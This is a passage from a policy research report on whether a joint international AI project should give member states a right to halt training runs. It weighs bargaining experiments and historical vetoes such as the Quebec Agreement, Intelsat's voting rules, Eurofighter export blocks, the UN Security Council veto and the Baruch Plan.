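Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides who gets a veto. Most veto experiments use a similar game, in which one member of a small group proposes how to divide some money and the group votes. If the proposal fails, the amount shrinks and the group tries again. Delay therefore costs the group money, as it would in an AI project whose chips stood idle.

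Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, gave one member of a three-person group the power to block any division of the money. Groups with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus than groups without one. The veto player got more of the money, and the others were much more willing to compromise. The experiment covered both urgent and less urgent decisions. In Sung (2007), *Essays on veto bargaining games*, the money shrinks by 50% after each failed proposal in urgent committees and by 5% in the others.

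These results give a leading state some reason to fear a rival with a unilateral halt right, because a member that can refuse to let work restart can expect concessions from the rest. The results also give a cautious state the same reason to worry about weighted voting rules that let the leading state alone block decisions.

When everyone has a veto, the bargaining changes. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, had 48 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three over 15 periods. The money shrank by 10% after each failed round. Half the students needed a majority to agree and the other half needed unanimity:

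| Result | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that passed in the first round | 87% | 70% |
| Offers at the theoretical minimum (about 30% of the money) that people rejected | 48% | 64% |
| Typical treatment of the third player | Usually got nothing in later periods | Almost always got at least 30% |

Proposals failed more often under unanimity, partly because they needed an extra vote. People were also more likely under unanimity to reject an offer that was no better than what they could expect in the next round. Miller and Vanberg suggest this is because someone who rejects an offer under majority rule risks getting nothing next time, while someone with a veto cannot be left out. The voting rule made no clear difference to how often people rejected more generous offers.

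The delay cost little. A first-round failure cost the group £2, so the average loss was about £0.60 under unanimity and £0.26 under majority rule. For the extra £0.34, unanimity made each player almost certain to get a reasonable share. A cautious person who did not know their role in advance might well prefer it. A leading state could lose much more from delay, because its competitors would gain on it.

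The sample is small, and the difference in passage rates is only just significant (p = 0.04). Miller and Vanberg warn that their test may overstate this significance because it treats repeated decisions by the same people as independent. But later work supports the main finding. In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014), unanimity caused more delay in both small and large groups. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, players could talk before each proposal, but every second of talk increased the risk that the game would end without a deal. They still talked longer under unanimity.

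In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2023) let the amount of money being divided change unpredictably, so a group could sometimes gain by waiting. In theory, a majority may settle too early because its members fear that a later deal will exclude them. Under unanimity nobody has this fear, so the group waits when waiting is worthwhile. The results supported these predictions. If a few weeks of tests could make a training run much safer, a unanimity rule's slowness might be an advantage.

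*Why do People Veto?* (2000) comes closest to measuring how the two sides value a veto. The experiment used a version of the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder can reject the division. The researchers varied the strength of the responder's veto and asked responders how much money each level was worth to them. Proposers feared a stronger veto more, while responders cared about having a veto but not about how strong it was.

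If governments behaved the same way, a weak halt right would be a good compromise. A member that could stop a run for two weeks might feel almost as secure as one that could stop it indefinitely, while the leading state would have much less to fear. This would support the graduated rules in the worked example. But the responders were protecting a share of some money, and a government that feared a catastrophe would surely care whether its halt lasted long enough to prevent one.

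### Letting people refuse to join

In all of these bargaining experiments, the researchers assigned people to groups, so the results show how members with vetoes behave but not whether a veto would deter someone from joining.

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) tested an organisation that people could refuse to join. Players in groups of four each had some money to keep or contribute to a fund that benefited the whole group. In each of 20 rounds, they first chose whether to take part in an organisation that would punish any member who did not contribute everything. They then learned how many others had volunteered. The organisation formed only if every volunteer approved, so any of them could veto its creation. Players who stayed out could still benefit from the fund without contributing, and the organisation could not punish them.

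A simplified example with invented numbers shows the temptation. Four players start with 10 each, and every unit in the fund pays 0.4 to each player. The organisation costs nothing.

| Players who join | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | No members | 10 |
| Three | 12 | 22 |
| Four | 16 | No outsiders |

If players care only about their own money, three should join and one should stay out. The three members each get 12 instead of 10, and the outsider gets even more. In Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment, however, 70 to 100% of groups had formed an organisation by the final rounds, and on average about three-quarters of the organisations included all four players. Volunteers were often unwilling to approve a smaller organisation that would have made them better off, because outsiders would have benefited from their contributions.

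Kosfeld and colleagues explain this by a concern for fairness. Players also had little to gain from staying out if they expected the others to abandon an incomplete organisation. The founders' veto may therefore have helped to recruit everyone, but it also left some groups with no organisation.

This would help a joint AI project only if the leading state needed the others. In the experiment, an outsider got the highest payoff only if the others went ahead. A leading state with its own AI programme would lose much less than that outsider if the others gave up. European governments also launched the European Future AI Initiative without the United States, whereas many of the laboratory volunteers were unwilling to begin with an incomplete group.

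The experiment does not show whether a different rule would have made people more or less willing to volunteer, because founding the organisation always required unanimous approval. Volunteers also used their veto before any work began, and no member could stop the organisation once it existed.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Could people refuse to join? |
|---|---|---|
| Kagel and colleagues | Whether one member had a veto | No |
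| Miller and Vanberg | Majority or unanimity | No |
| Agranov and colleagues | Majority or unanimity when waiting might pay | No |
| *Why do People Veto?* | The strength of one person's veto | No, but it measured what a veto was worth to them |
| Kosfeld and colleagues | How much each contribution to the fund was worth to the players | Yes |

### Where the two kinds of evidence agree

Treaty statistics and laboratory experiments both suggest that the power to block or suspend cooperation is valuable to members that fear a bad outcome. States that could use the trade safety valve were more likely to join the WTO, and players with a veto in the experiments rarely ended up with nothing. This supports the claim that a halt right would reassure cautious states, although the evidence that it would make them more likely to join comes mainly from the trade study.

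The treaty statistics and the experiments also both suggest that unanimity works better in small groups, though for partly different reasons. Governments may avoid it in large organisations because they expect deadlock. In Miller and Vanberg's later experiment, larger groups did fail to agree more often, but unanimity added no more delay than it did in small groups. The players all wanted money, whereas governments in a large organisation have different aims, which may explain why real founders find unanimity so much harder to accept than the players did.

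There is much less evidence that a halt right deters a leading state. Proposers in the ultimatum game feared a stronger veto, and veto players in committees took a larger share, so a leading state has reason to be wary. But none of these studies tested whether a participant with a good alternative to joining stays out because a rival would have a veto.

The experiments and treaty studies also do not test the intermediate thresholds that looked most promising in the worked example. The experiments compare majority rule with unanimity, or one veto player with none, and the treaty studies use similarly broad categories. A rule that lets two of ten members halt the work falls between these categories.

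A modified version of Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment could test both points. Before players decided whether to join, the researchers would tell them how many members had to agree to stop the shared work. One player could earn almost as much alone, and another would profit from the first player's delay. If the first player joined less often when one member could stop the work than when two had to agree, the difference would directly measure how much a unilateral right deters a leading participant.

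Researchers could use a survey experiment to study a similar question about AI. Respondents would all read about the same international project, but with different halt thresholds, and say whether their country should join. Their answers would indicate how far public opinion would allow a government to accept a halt right, but not whether it would sign, since that decision would also depend on military advice, commercial pressure and its rivals' actions.

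## Joint technology projects in which a partner could stop the others

Governments have bargained over vetoes in joint projects where the stakes were far higher than the prize money in an experiment. In each of the four projects below, at least one partner could block something the others wanted to do with a shared technology, or would have been able to if the plan had gone ahead. None let a partner stop development work already under way, so each is only a partial guide to a halt right in a joint AI project.

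| Project | What a partner could stop | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement (1943) | Use of an atomic bomb against a third country | Britain or the US alone |
| Multilateral Force (debated in the 1960s) | Firing of jointly owned nuclear missiles | The US alone; in some versions, other members too |
| Intelsat (1964) | Important decisions, such as contracts and launches | The US alone; European members together, in some cases for only 60 days |
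| Eurofighter Typhoon | Sales to countries outside the programme | Any partner that refused to export its parts |

### Britain's consent to the atomic bomb

Britain began serious work on an atomic bomb before the US did, but in wartime it lacked the steel and skilled workers to build even a pilot plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, worried that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset", according to Brown's history of nuclear cooperation between the two countries. The Americans were reluctant to let British scientists into their project, and the standoff lasted until August 1943. By then British officials had concluded that a British bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war in Europe. The Americans thought British help useful in some areas but no longer essential.

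At Quebec, President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill ended the standoff. The *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943) barred the United States and Britain from using the bomb against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. Each also needed the other's consent to pass information about the project to third parties. In return for access, Britain let the US president decide its share of any postwar industrial benefits. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Canada's seat did not give it a veto over the bomb's use.

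The consent clause formally bound both countries equally, but only the US was going to have bombs, so in practice it gave Britain a veto. Robert Lovett, the US under secretary of state, later said that Britain wanted the veto because it feared reprisals against its own country if the US used the bomb in Europe, according to the US defence secretary Forrestal in *Memorandum of Conversation*. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was uneasy about the clause from the start.

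Britain's veto is surprising because, in Slapin's model, a reluctant state wins one only if it could manage on its own and its partner needs it to stay. Britain barely met either condition. Roosevelt may have seen little risk in the clause because the two countries were fighting the same enemies, and a British refusal must have seemed unlikely. Secrecy also made the clause easier to grant. The US Congress did not learn of the agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

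In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a memorandum that envisaged using the bomb against Japan after "mature consideration". Britain gave the matter very little consideration. Hymans (2009) recounts in *Britain and Hiroshima* that Field Marshal Wilson, Britain's military representative on the Combined Policy Committee, told London on 30 April 1945 that the Americans would soon need an answer. Churchill and Anderson discussed the proper form for giving consent, and Churchill initialled the text on 1 July. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that Wilson conveyed Britain's agreement at the Pentagon on 4 July.

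Britain's consent covered any number of atomic attacks on Japan. Britain gave it twelve days before the first test explosion, when nobody had yet seen the weapon work. A state whose only power is to approve an AI training run in advance would be in much the same position, because it would have to decide before anyone had seen the trained system work.

Historians disagree about whether Britain could have refused. The official historians John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing held that Britain was too weak to do more than approve what the Americans wanted, and that the British hoped consenting readily would help them keep American cooperation after the war. Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein argue instead that Churchill wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, in which case he had no reason to refuse.

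Hymans thinks both accounts are wrong to treat Britain as a single actor. Anderson, the ambassador Lord Halifax and the science adviser Lord Cherwell all had reservations about using the bomb without more diplomatic preparation. Halifax went to Stimson on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning. But Churchill refused to brief the military chiefs or the full Cabinet, and wrote "What can they do about it?" beside one of Anderson's requests to tell more people. The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* points out that no British Cabinet or Cabinet committee had taken part in any nuclear decision before Clement Attlee replaced Churchill in July 1945.

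On this account, the veto did not restrain the US because the one man who held it agreed with the Americans and avoided hearing from people who disagreed. Forethought's kill switches have the same weakness, since they would belong to the leaders of the founding countries. A cautious state might reduce this weakness through its own law, for example by requiring its leader to consult the national safety institute before deciding against a halt.

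The Quebec Agreement gave the US and Britain each a veto over the other's use of the bomb and over the other's sharing of nuclear information with third countries. The veto on sharing information had more effect, and only the US, the stronger partner, made the other change its plans. In 1944, the US discovered that Britain had secretly promised to share nuclear information with France after the war in exchange for the use of French patents. The US and Canada objected that this broke the agreement, and Britain went back on its promise.

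### How Britain lost its veto

The two governments tried to replace the agreement as soon as the war ended. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, describes how the attempt failed. In November 1945, President Truman, British Prime Minister Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". By April 1946, Attlee argued that the statement entitled Britain to help with its own reactors, while Truman replied that it covered only basic science. Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which severely limited what the US could share.

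By September 1947, nobody had settled whether the consent clause still applied. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1947), Forrestal asked that month whether the wartime agreement bound the US, and an official answered that the US had never taken a firm position.

Congress's atomic energy committee had learned of the veto that May, and its members' fury forced the administration to act. In November, Lovett told two senior Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, that the State Department intended to scrap the clause and ask Britain to ship most of its uranium stockpile to Canada. Forrestal records that Vandenberg approved of the plan but warned that, if it failed, he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain. Britain badly needed that aid, which was part of the Marshall Plan for rebuilding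 Europe. According to the memorandum, the senators believed that the US needed Canada's consent as well as Britain's, although the agreement's text does not require it.

U.S. State Department officials did not want to trade aid for uranium. In the department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), Lovett argued that no British government could be expected to give up such an important asset for a sum that would hardly ease its financial crisis. He also feared the reaction elsewhere in Europe. But he warned that Congress might write uranium conditions into the aid legislation if the talks failed, so the threat remained during the negotiations.

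The British veto ended on 7 January 1948, when a new arrangement replaced the Quebec Agreement. The US got most of the available uranium ore, in return for exchanging information with Britain and Canada in nine areas. Arneson admits that the US applied the exchange more restrictively than Britain would have liked. Lovett later said that ending the veto was one of the main reasons for the new arrangement (Jones 2011, *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation*).

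Britain had held its veto for less than four and a half years and had never used it, yet the US put considerable effort into removing it. This is good evidence that a leading state may object to a partner's veto even when the partner is a close ally with no record of obstruction. The president had accepted the clause in secret during a war, and Congress rejected it after finding out. A treaty creating a joint AI project would be public from the beginning, so a similar objection would probably come before the leading state joined.

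From 1950 to 1954, Britain pressed the US for a formal promise to consult it before using the bomb, but the US insisted on deciding alone. However, the US had important airbases in Britain and needed allied support in any general war. Jones concludes that this gave British views some power to restrain the US. Britain's territory therefore still gave it influence after it had lost its legal right. Control over chipmaking equipment might do the same for a member of a joint AI project.

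The Quebec veto applied to the use of a finished weapon. If Britain had refused in July 1945, the US would still have had its bombs and could have kept making more while the two governments argued. A halt right would stop development, so the leading state would give up more by granting one. The question of whether to use it would also come up repeatedly during a project, whereas Britain gave its consent once. Britain had no physical means of enforcing its veto and could only rely on the American government to keep its promise.

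### The Multilateral Force

By 1960, some of America's NATO allies doubted that it would use nuclear weapons to defend them if that meant losing American cities. Britain already had its own bomb, France had just tested one, and US officials worried that West Germany might eventually want one too. In December 1960, the US proposed a nuclear force that NATO members would own together. From 1963, governments debated a plan for a fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, with sailors from several countries in each crew.

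The strongest supporters of the force were a group of US State Department officials and the West German government, which was prepared to pay around 40% of the cost. Italy, Belgium, Greece, Turkey and the Netherlands joined the talks. Britain took part reluctantly and France refused. Sailors from seven countries served together on an American destroyer in 1964 and 1965 to show that the idea was practical.

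The US intended to keep a veto over firing the Multilateral Force's missiles, and some versions of the plan gave other members one as well. Governments that worried about West Germany getting control of nuclear weapons wanted as many vetoes as possible. But every further veto made a response to an attack less certain, and governments that worried about American hesitation already gained little from a force that the US could refuse to fire.

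This uncertainty grows quickly with the number of members who must all agree to fire. If each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing after an attack (an invented figure), the missiles would be available 73% of the time with three members and only 43% with eight. An enemy might doubt the force even if every member was fairly determined.

West German ministers hoped that the members would eventually decide by majority vote. Some American officials suggested that the US might one day give up its veto if Western Europe united politically. Either change would have made the force more useful to Europeans who doubted the US. But it could also have let West Germany help launch nuclear weapons without American consent, a prospect that alarmed Britain, the Soviet Union and many members of Congress. The Atlantic Nuclear Force, which Harold Wilson's new Labour government proposed as an alternative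 in late 1964, kept American and British vetoes.

The veto question made the plan hard to save, because any voting rule that satisfied one group gave another a reason to object. It was probably not the only reason the plan failed. De Gaulle wanted nuclear weapons under purely French command, and no voting rule would have changed his mind. Wilson had a majority of only a few seats in Parliament, and his party disliked the scheme. Critics also thought the ships would be easy to track, and the Soviet Union treated the force as an obstacle to a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. President Johnson stopped pressing the allies in December 1964, before they had agreed on a rule for firing, and the plan faded over the next two years.

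In 1966, NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group instead. It gave allies a regular part in discussions of nuclear policy but no control over American weapons. West Germany, the ally the US had most wanted to reassure, accepted this and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Some cautious states might likewise settle for information and consultation in a joint AI project. But West Germany wanted protection that only the US could provide, and it depended on American troops with or without the fleet. A state that feared the joint project itself would be less likely to accept consultation in place of a halt right.

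The stakes for the leading state were also lower than they would be in AI. Other members' vetoes would have applied to 200 missiles, while the US kept thousands of nuclear weapons under its own command. Under Forethought's design, a halt would stop all of the leading state's frontier training. Delay would also do more harm in AI, because a disagreement over whether to continue a training run costs the members money from the first day. The owners of a nuclear deterrent can disagree for years in peacetime without losing anything, because it deters without being fired.

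### Intelsat's voting rules

Intelsat, the satellite organisation whose structure MacAskill borrowed for his AI design, is a more encouraging case. The US had a large technical lead and could have built a global network without partners. Congress created a company, COMSAT, to build it in 1962, and COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before any international agreement existed.

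Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US wanted partners because its outside option, though technically strong, was politically weak. The US was losing the space race and hoped for a quick propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which a network imposed by one country would not have provided. It also wanted to reach developing countries, whereas the telephone company AT&T was planning a system that would mainly have served rich ones. And it needed other governments to reserve radio frequencies and allow ground stations on their territory.

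European governments wanted access to the technology and a say in running the network. They considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they did not have the means, so they negotiated as a bloc. The US responded by insisting that Canada, Japan and Australia join the talks as a counterweight. It left out developing countries and the United Nations because it expected them to demand one vote per country.

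The members signed interim agreements in August 1964. Each had votes in proportion to its expected use of the network, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long calls within a country, and this raised the American share because of places such as Hawaii and Guam. The US began with 60.1% of the votes. New members could take up to 17% between them, which would shrink every founder's share in proportion, but the US could not fall below 50.5%. (Shrinking 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%, so the guarantee must have rested on a slightly higher starting share or on a separate rule.)

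The US had a permanent majority of the votes, so nothing could pass without it. But on fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of partners with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so even with all three the US still needed another 4 percentage points from Europe. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for decisions about satellites, budgets, contracts and launches.

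| Type of decision | Extra votes the US needed | Could the European members block it together? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | No |
| Important, in the first 60 days | 12.5% | Yes |
| Satellites, budgets, contracts and launches, after 60 days | 8.5% | Only if Canada, Japan or Australia sided with them |
| Other important matters, after 60 days | 12.5% | Yes |

The three non-European allies together held exactly the 8.5% of votes that the US needed from other members after 60 days, so it could then go ahead over united European opposition only with the support of all three. The allies' share would also shrink as new members joined, to about 7.1% if the newcomers took their full 17%. If the threshold stayed at 8.5%, the US would then need a little more support from the newcomers or from Europe.

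In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously. The rules may still have mattered, because a government that could be outvoted after 60 days had a reason to compromise sooner, and the US had a reason to offer something to avoid the wait. The votes do not show how much each side conceded beforehand.

Europe accepted this weak position partly because it was temporary. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans made the US promise to negotiate permanent terms later, when Europe would be stronger. The US traded future influence for speed and control of the first big decisions, such as which type of satellite to use. The organisation took two years to set up and had global coverage by 1969.

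Talks on the permanent terms began that year, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the US at 40% of the votes, however much it used the network, so it could no longer win even an ordinary weighted vote alone. COMSAT lost management of the system, with a transition period until 1979. The agreements also let members set up separate regional networks, which the US had wanted to keep banned.

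The US nevertheless stayed in. It already had the kind of network it wanted, and it kept considerable power outside the voting rules. Europe had no satellite launcher of its own until 1979, so when France and Germany launched a regional communications satellite in 1974, they had to use an American rocket. A leading state may find it easier to give up votes if its partners still depend on it for something essential.

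This is the clearest of the four cases in which a leading state accepted limits on its control and remained a member for decades. But the limits were much weaker than a unilateral halt right, because no single ally could block a decision unless the others' votes were already close to the threshold. The European members had to act together, and on the matters most likely to delay the work, they could obstruct the US for only two months without help from elsewhere.

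A two-month delay would matter more in AI than it did in satellites. At METR's estimated rate of progress, a competitor that kept working for 60 days would lengthen its models' time horizon by a factor of about 1.5. A state with a comfortable lead could probably still tolerate the delay. The rule resembles the graduated halts in the worked example.

Intelsat's members voted on satellites they had not yet bought or launched. A member that became worried about a satellite in service could not have it switched off, and a satellite that went ahead against Europe's wishes did not endanger Europe. A cautious state in an AI project might find a 60-day delay worthless if the other members could then continue a run that it considered catastrophic, unless the extra time was likely to produce evidence that changed their minds.

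Intelsat's sequence might also suit AI poorly. Its allied members had the least influence in the early years and gained more as the American lead shrank. Forethought notes that the US may be less willing to make such a promise if it expects its lead in AI to grow. If the lead did grow, its partners would have no improving alternative with which to enforce the promise, and the most dangerous decisions could come before the permanent terms took effect. But the US depends on allied countries for advanced chips and the machines that make them, which would give its partners an advantage that Europe lacked in 1964.

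### Export vetoes in joint fighter programmes

In joint fighter programmes, the power to stop a partner often comes from how members divide the work. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain build the Eurofighter Typhoon together, and each makes certain parts for every aircraft. Germany makes the centre fuselage, so if the German government refuses to license the export of German parts, Britain cannot deliver a complete Typhoon to its customer.

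Britain had this problem with Saudi Arabia, which had 72 Typhoons and signed a memorandum of intent in March 2018 to buy another 48. In October 2018, Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and Germany suspended arms exports to Saudi Arabia. Many German politicians also objected to the Saudi role in the war in Yemen. Britain led the sale and urged Germany to relent, but as late as July 2023 Chancellor Olaf Scholz ruled out a decision soon to supply the aircraft.

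In January 2024, Germany's foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, announced that Germany would no longer block the British sale, citing Saudi Arabia's role in shooting down missiles that Houthi forces in Yemen had fired at Israel. The block had lasted just over five years. Lifting it did not produce a quick sale, because Saudi Arabia had other options. It had enquired about France's Rafale fighter, and in November 2025 President Trump said that the US would sell it F-35s.

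Germany also held up Turkey's purchase of Typhoons until July 2025, and that October Britain signed a contract to supply 20 of them for about £8 billion. In both cases Germany gave way for its own political reasons, and its partners had no way to overrule it by vote.

The German restrictions also affected products in which Germany had a much smaller share. They delayed deliveries of the European Meteor missile to Saudi Arabia. In 2019, Airbus looked for ways to remove German components from its C295 transport aircraft, although they made up only about 4% of it, and European arms companies began to discuss "German-free" equipment. That October, France and Germany agreed that neither would normally block the other's exports if its own parts made up less than 20% of a product's value, but Germany kept its veto over the largest joint projects.

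Partners can respond to a veto by designing the next product without the country that used it. In a joint AI project, a leading state that resented a halt might stop buying a partner's chipmaking equipment as soon as it had a substitute, or move its data centres out of that partner's territory. This would take years, so it would not help the leading state during the halt. But before calling a halt, a cautious state would have to consider how much future influence it would lose by doing so.

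Projects to build the next generation of fighters give some idea of how export vetoes affect membership. In December 2022, Britain, Italy and Japan agreed to develop a fighter together by 2035 under the Global Combat Air Programme. Germany was already working on a different fighter with France and Spain, so its absence is weak evidence that Britain was avoiding a German veto. But exports did matter to the British and Italian governments, which hoped foreign sales would spread the high cost of development.

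Japan was a potential obstacle because it had long prohibited most exports of lethal weapons. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida argued that Japan would have less influence over the aircraft's design if it could not help to export it. Komeito, the junior party in his coalition, was reluctant to relax the rules. In March 2024, the Cabinet agreed to allow exports of the finished fighter to other countries, with several conditions:

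- The buyer must have an agreement with Japan on transfers of defence equipment, which 15 countries had at the time.
- Japan will not export the aircraft to a country where fighting is taking place.
- The Cabinet must approve each sale separately.

Japan gave up a general ban but kept the ability to refuse a particular customer. Since all three countries will make parts of the aircraft, a Japanese refusal could still obstruct a British or Italian sale. Britain and Italy accepted this risk in exchange for Japanese money and technology. They might not have done so if Japan could also have stopped the aircraft's development.

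An export veto deprives the partners of income and influence abroad, but they can still build and fly the aircraft for their own air forces. The nearest equivalent in AI is a veto over giving outsiders access to a finished model. But the way the export veto is enforced is closer to a kill switch than anything in the Quebec Agreement was. Britain could not complete the aircraft without German parts, so Germany did not have to trust Britain to respect its refusal.

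Germany's objection also depended on who the customer was and what it had done, so no technical test could have settled the dispute. Some halts in a joint AI project would raise the same problem, for example if one member objected to another's military use of the model. Letting experts end a halt once they judged the system safe would not resolve such a case, and a government with an unlimited unilateral right to halt could keep the work stopped until its own politics changed.

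## Treaties in which states bargained over a veto or a halt

The partners in those technology projects were mostly allies, but rivals have also bargained over blocking powers, in agreements on war, atomic energy, Antarctic mining and sanctions. Some of these powers let one state stop an activity and others let one state prevent anyone from stopping it, but diplomats have called both a "veto".

### The Security Council veto

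Most decisions in the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations (UN), needed the agreement of every member present. This veto did not persuade the US to join. Senators objected to Article X, which committed members to defend one another's territory whatever the League later voted.

The founders of the UN gave only the US, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China a veto in the Security Council, which can order sanctions and military action. James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, finds that the leaders of all the main Allied powers wanted a veto but disagreed about whether a state could use it in its own disputes. The Soviet Union insisted on that right because it would have few friends on the Council. At Yalta in February 1945, the Allies agreed that a party to a dispute would abstain when the Council voted on a peaceful settlement, but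 could veto sanctions or force against itself.

President Truman later wrote that the Senate would not have passed any arrangement without a veto. It approved the UN Charter, which included one, by 89 votes to 2. Van der Merwe and Hadshar, in their preliminary *Research note on the UN Charter*, judge that some form of veto was close to inevitable, because Congress required a US veto and the Soviet Union would then have needed one too. James thinks the number and scope of the vetoes could easily have been different, but he agrees that there would have been no UN without vetoes for the US, the Soviet Union and Britain.

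The great powers therefore probably would not have joined the United Nations without the Security Council veto. But the veto is not a halt right, because it lets a permanent member block a resolution to end its own war without letting it stop another state's. The nearest equivalent in a joint AI project would be a leading state's right to block any halt.

About twenty delegations tried to narrow the veto at the San Francisco conference, which finished the UN Charter between April and June 1945. Dee's *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter* describes the campaign of their best-known spokesman, Australian foreign minister H.V. Evatt. He accepted a veto over enforcement, because the great powers would do most of the fighting, but not over attempts to settle disputes peacefully. He also suggested requiring three vetoes to defeat a motion, an intermediate threshold of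 the kind that looked promising in the worked example. The great powers refused. Senator Tom Connally, a US delegate, ripped up a copy of the draft in front of the other delegates and told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto by tearing up the Charter. The responsible committee then approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

The smaller states did get something for accepting it. The United Nations yearbook for 1946–47 records these terms:

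- No single state can prevent the Council from discussing a dispute. The Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, claimed on 1 June that the veto covered even discussion, but Stalin gave way five days later.
- The General Assembly, where every member has one vote, can discuss anything within the scope of the Charter. It can also make recommendations, except on matters that the Council is handling.
- The Council needed seven votes out of eleven to act, so any five of its six elected members could block the great powers.
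- A state under armed attack can defend itself without waiting for the Council's permission.
- A member can leave in exceptional circumstances, for example if the others amend the Charter in a way that it cannot accept.

The right to withdraw from the United Nations helped with recruitment. *Termination of Membership in the United Nations* (1960) notes that some delegations expected trouble getting the Charter ratified at home if membership were permanent. It also explains that the right mattered more to smaller states because an amendment could bind them without their consent, but could not bind a permanent member of the Security Council that refused to ratify it.

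Several delegations said they would accept the veto more readily if a later conference could revise it. The UN Charter provided for the Assembly to consider holding such a conference after ten years, but the conference has never taken place. Foreign Policy In Focus calls this provision the "San Francisco promise" and describes it as the compromise that kept the negotiations from collapsing. Intelsat's European members did get to renegotiate, but by then their bargaining position had improved, and the US had no permanent right to block new terms.

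Smaller states accepted these terms because they had no good alternative. Connally said that the US could make an alliance with Britain and the Soviet Union "and be done with it". A cautious state might face a similar choice in AI if the leading states could build the project without it. It could still ask for a guarantee that nobody can suppress its test results or keep its concerns off the agenda. Such a guarantee would help it find allies for a halt but would not stop a training run.

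### The Baruch Plan

Within a year of the San Francisco conference, the US was arguing against the veto on atomic energy matters. On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could endanger world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. The US would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

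Baruch's speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for immediate and serious punishment for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. Under the UN Charter, any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed the punishment. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy, so that no state could use a veto to protect itself after breaking the agreement. He argued that there would be no time for long debate, because a state that seized a plant might build a bomb within twelve months.

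The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto over punishment. But its representative, Andrei Gromyko, accepted that inspectors could make decisions by majority under their own rules, according to Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. On 30 December the commission adopted a report that included the ban on vetoes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan got no further.

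The veto that the Soviet Union defended in 1946 would have let a violator block penalties against itself. Suppose one member of a joint AI project calls a halt, and the state that hosts the data centre restarts the machines anyway. If the host has the same veto over penalties, the halt achieves nothing. A project could therefore give every member a unilateral halt right without giving any member a veto over punishment, and a cautious state has good reason to ask for both rules together.

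A veto over punishment might not have protected a violator, either. The commission's report suggested that a grave violation could give other states a right of self-defence. If a veto had blocked the collective response, those states might have attacked the violator's plants, much as Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage an AI project they fear.

A leading state may accept majority voting quite easily when most of the voters are friendly to it. The US was the leading atomic power when it offered to give up a veto, but it could expect to win most votes, and the commission's vote of ten to none bore this out. Soviet delegates later complained that the Authority would be an American-run trust with a guaranteed majority. The US would also have kept its bombs during the transition, while other countries opened their uranium mines and laboratories to the Authority.

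The Baruch Plan may have failed because Stalin wanted his own bomb, rather than because of the dispute over the veto. He had launched a crash programme to build one in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses documents from Stalin's files to show that he and Molotov followed the negotiations closely, but expresses doubt that they thought an agreement possible or desirable. Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. At the time, another Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government was not interested in the proposals, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history. If the Soviet Union preferred its own bomb to any form of international control, it would not have joined under any voting rule. The case is therefore weak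 evidence that the wrong voting rule keeps a rival out.

### Mining in Antarctica

The Antarctic negotiations come closer to a halt right because they concerned whether one state could block an activity. In June 1988, after six years of talks, the Antarctic Treaty states agreed on a convention to regulate mining. It required consensus to open any area to mineral exploration and development, so one objecting state could keep an area closed.

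The 1988 Antarctic minerals convention could take effect only if every state with a territorial claim in Antarctica joined it. Australia and France, which both have claims, blocked it in 1989 by declining to ratify it, and pressed for a complete ban on mining instead. Tracey describes the change as rapid in *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*.

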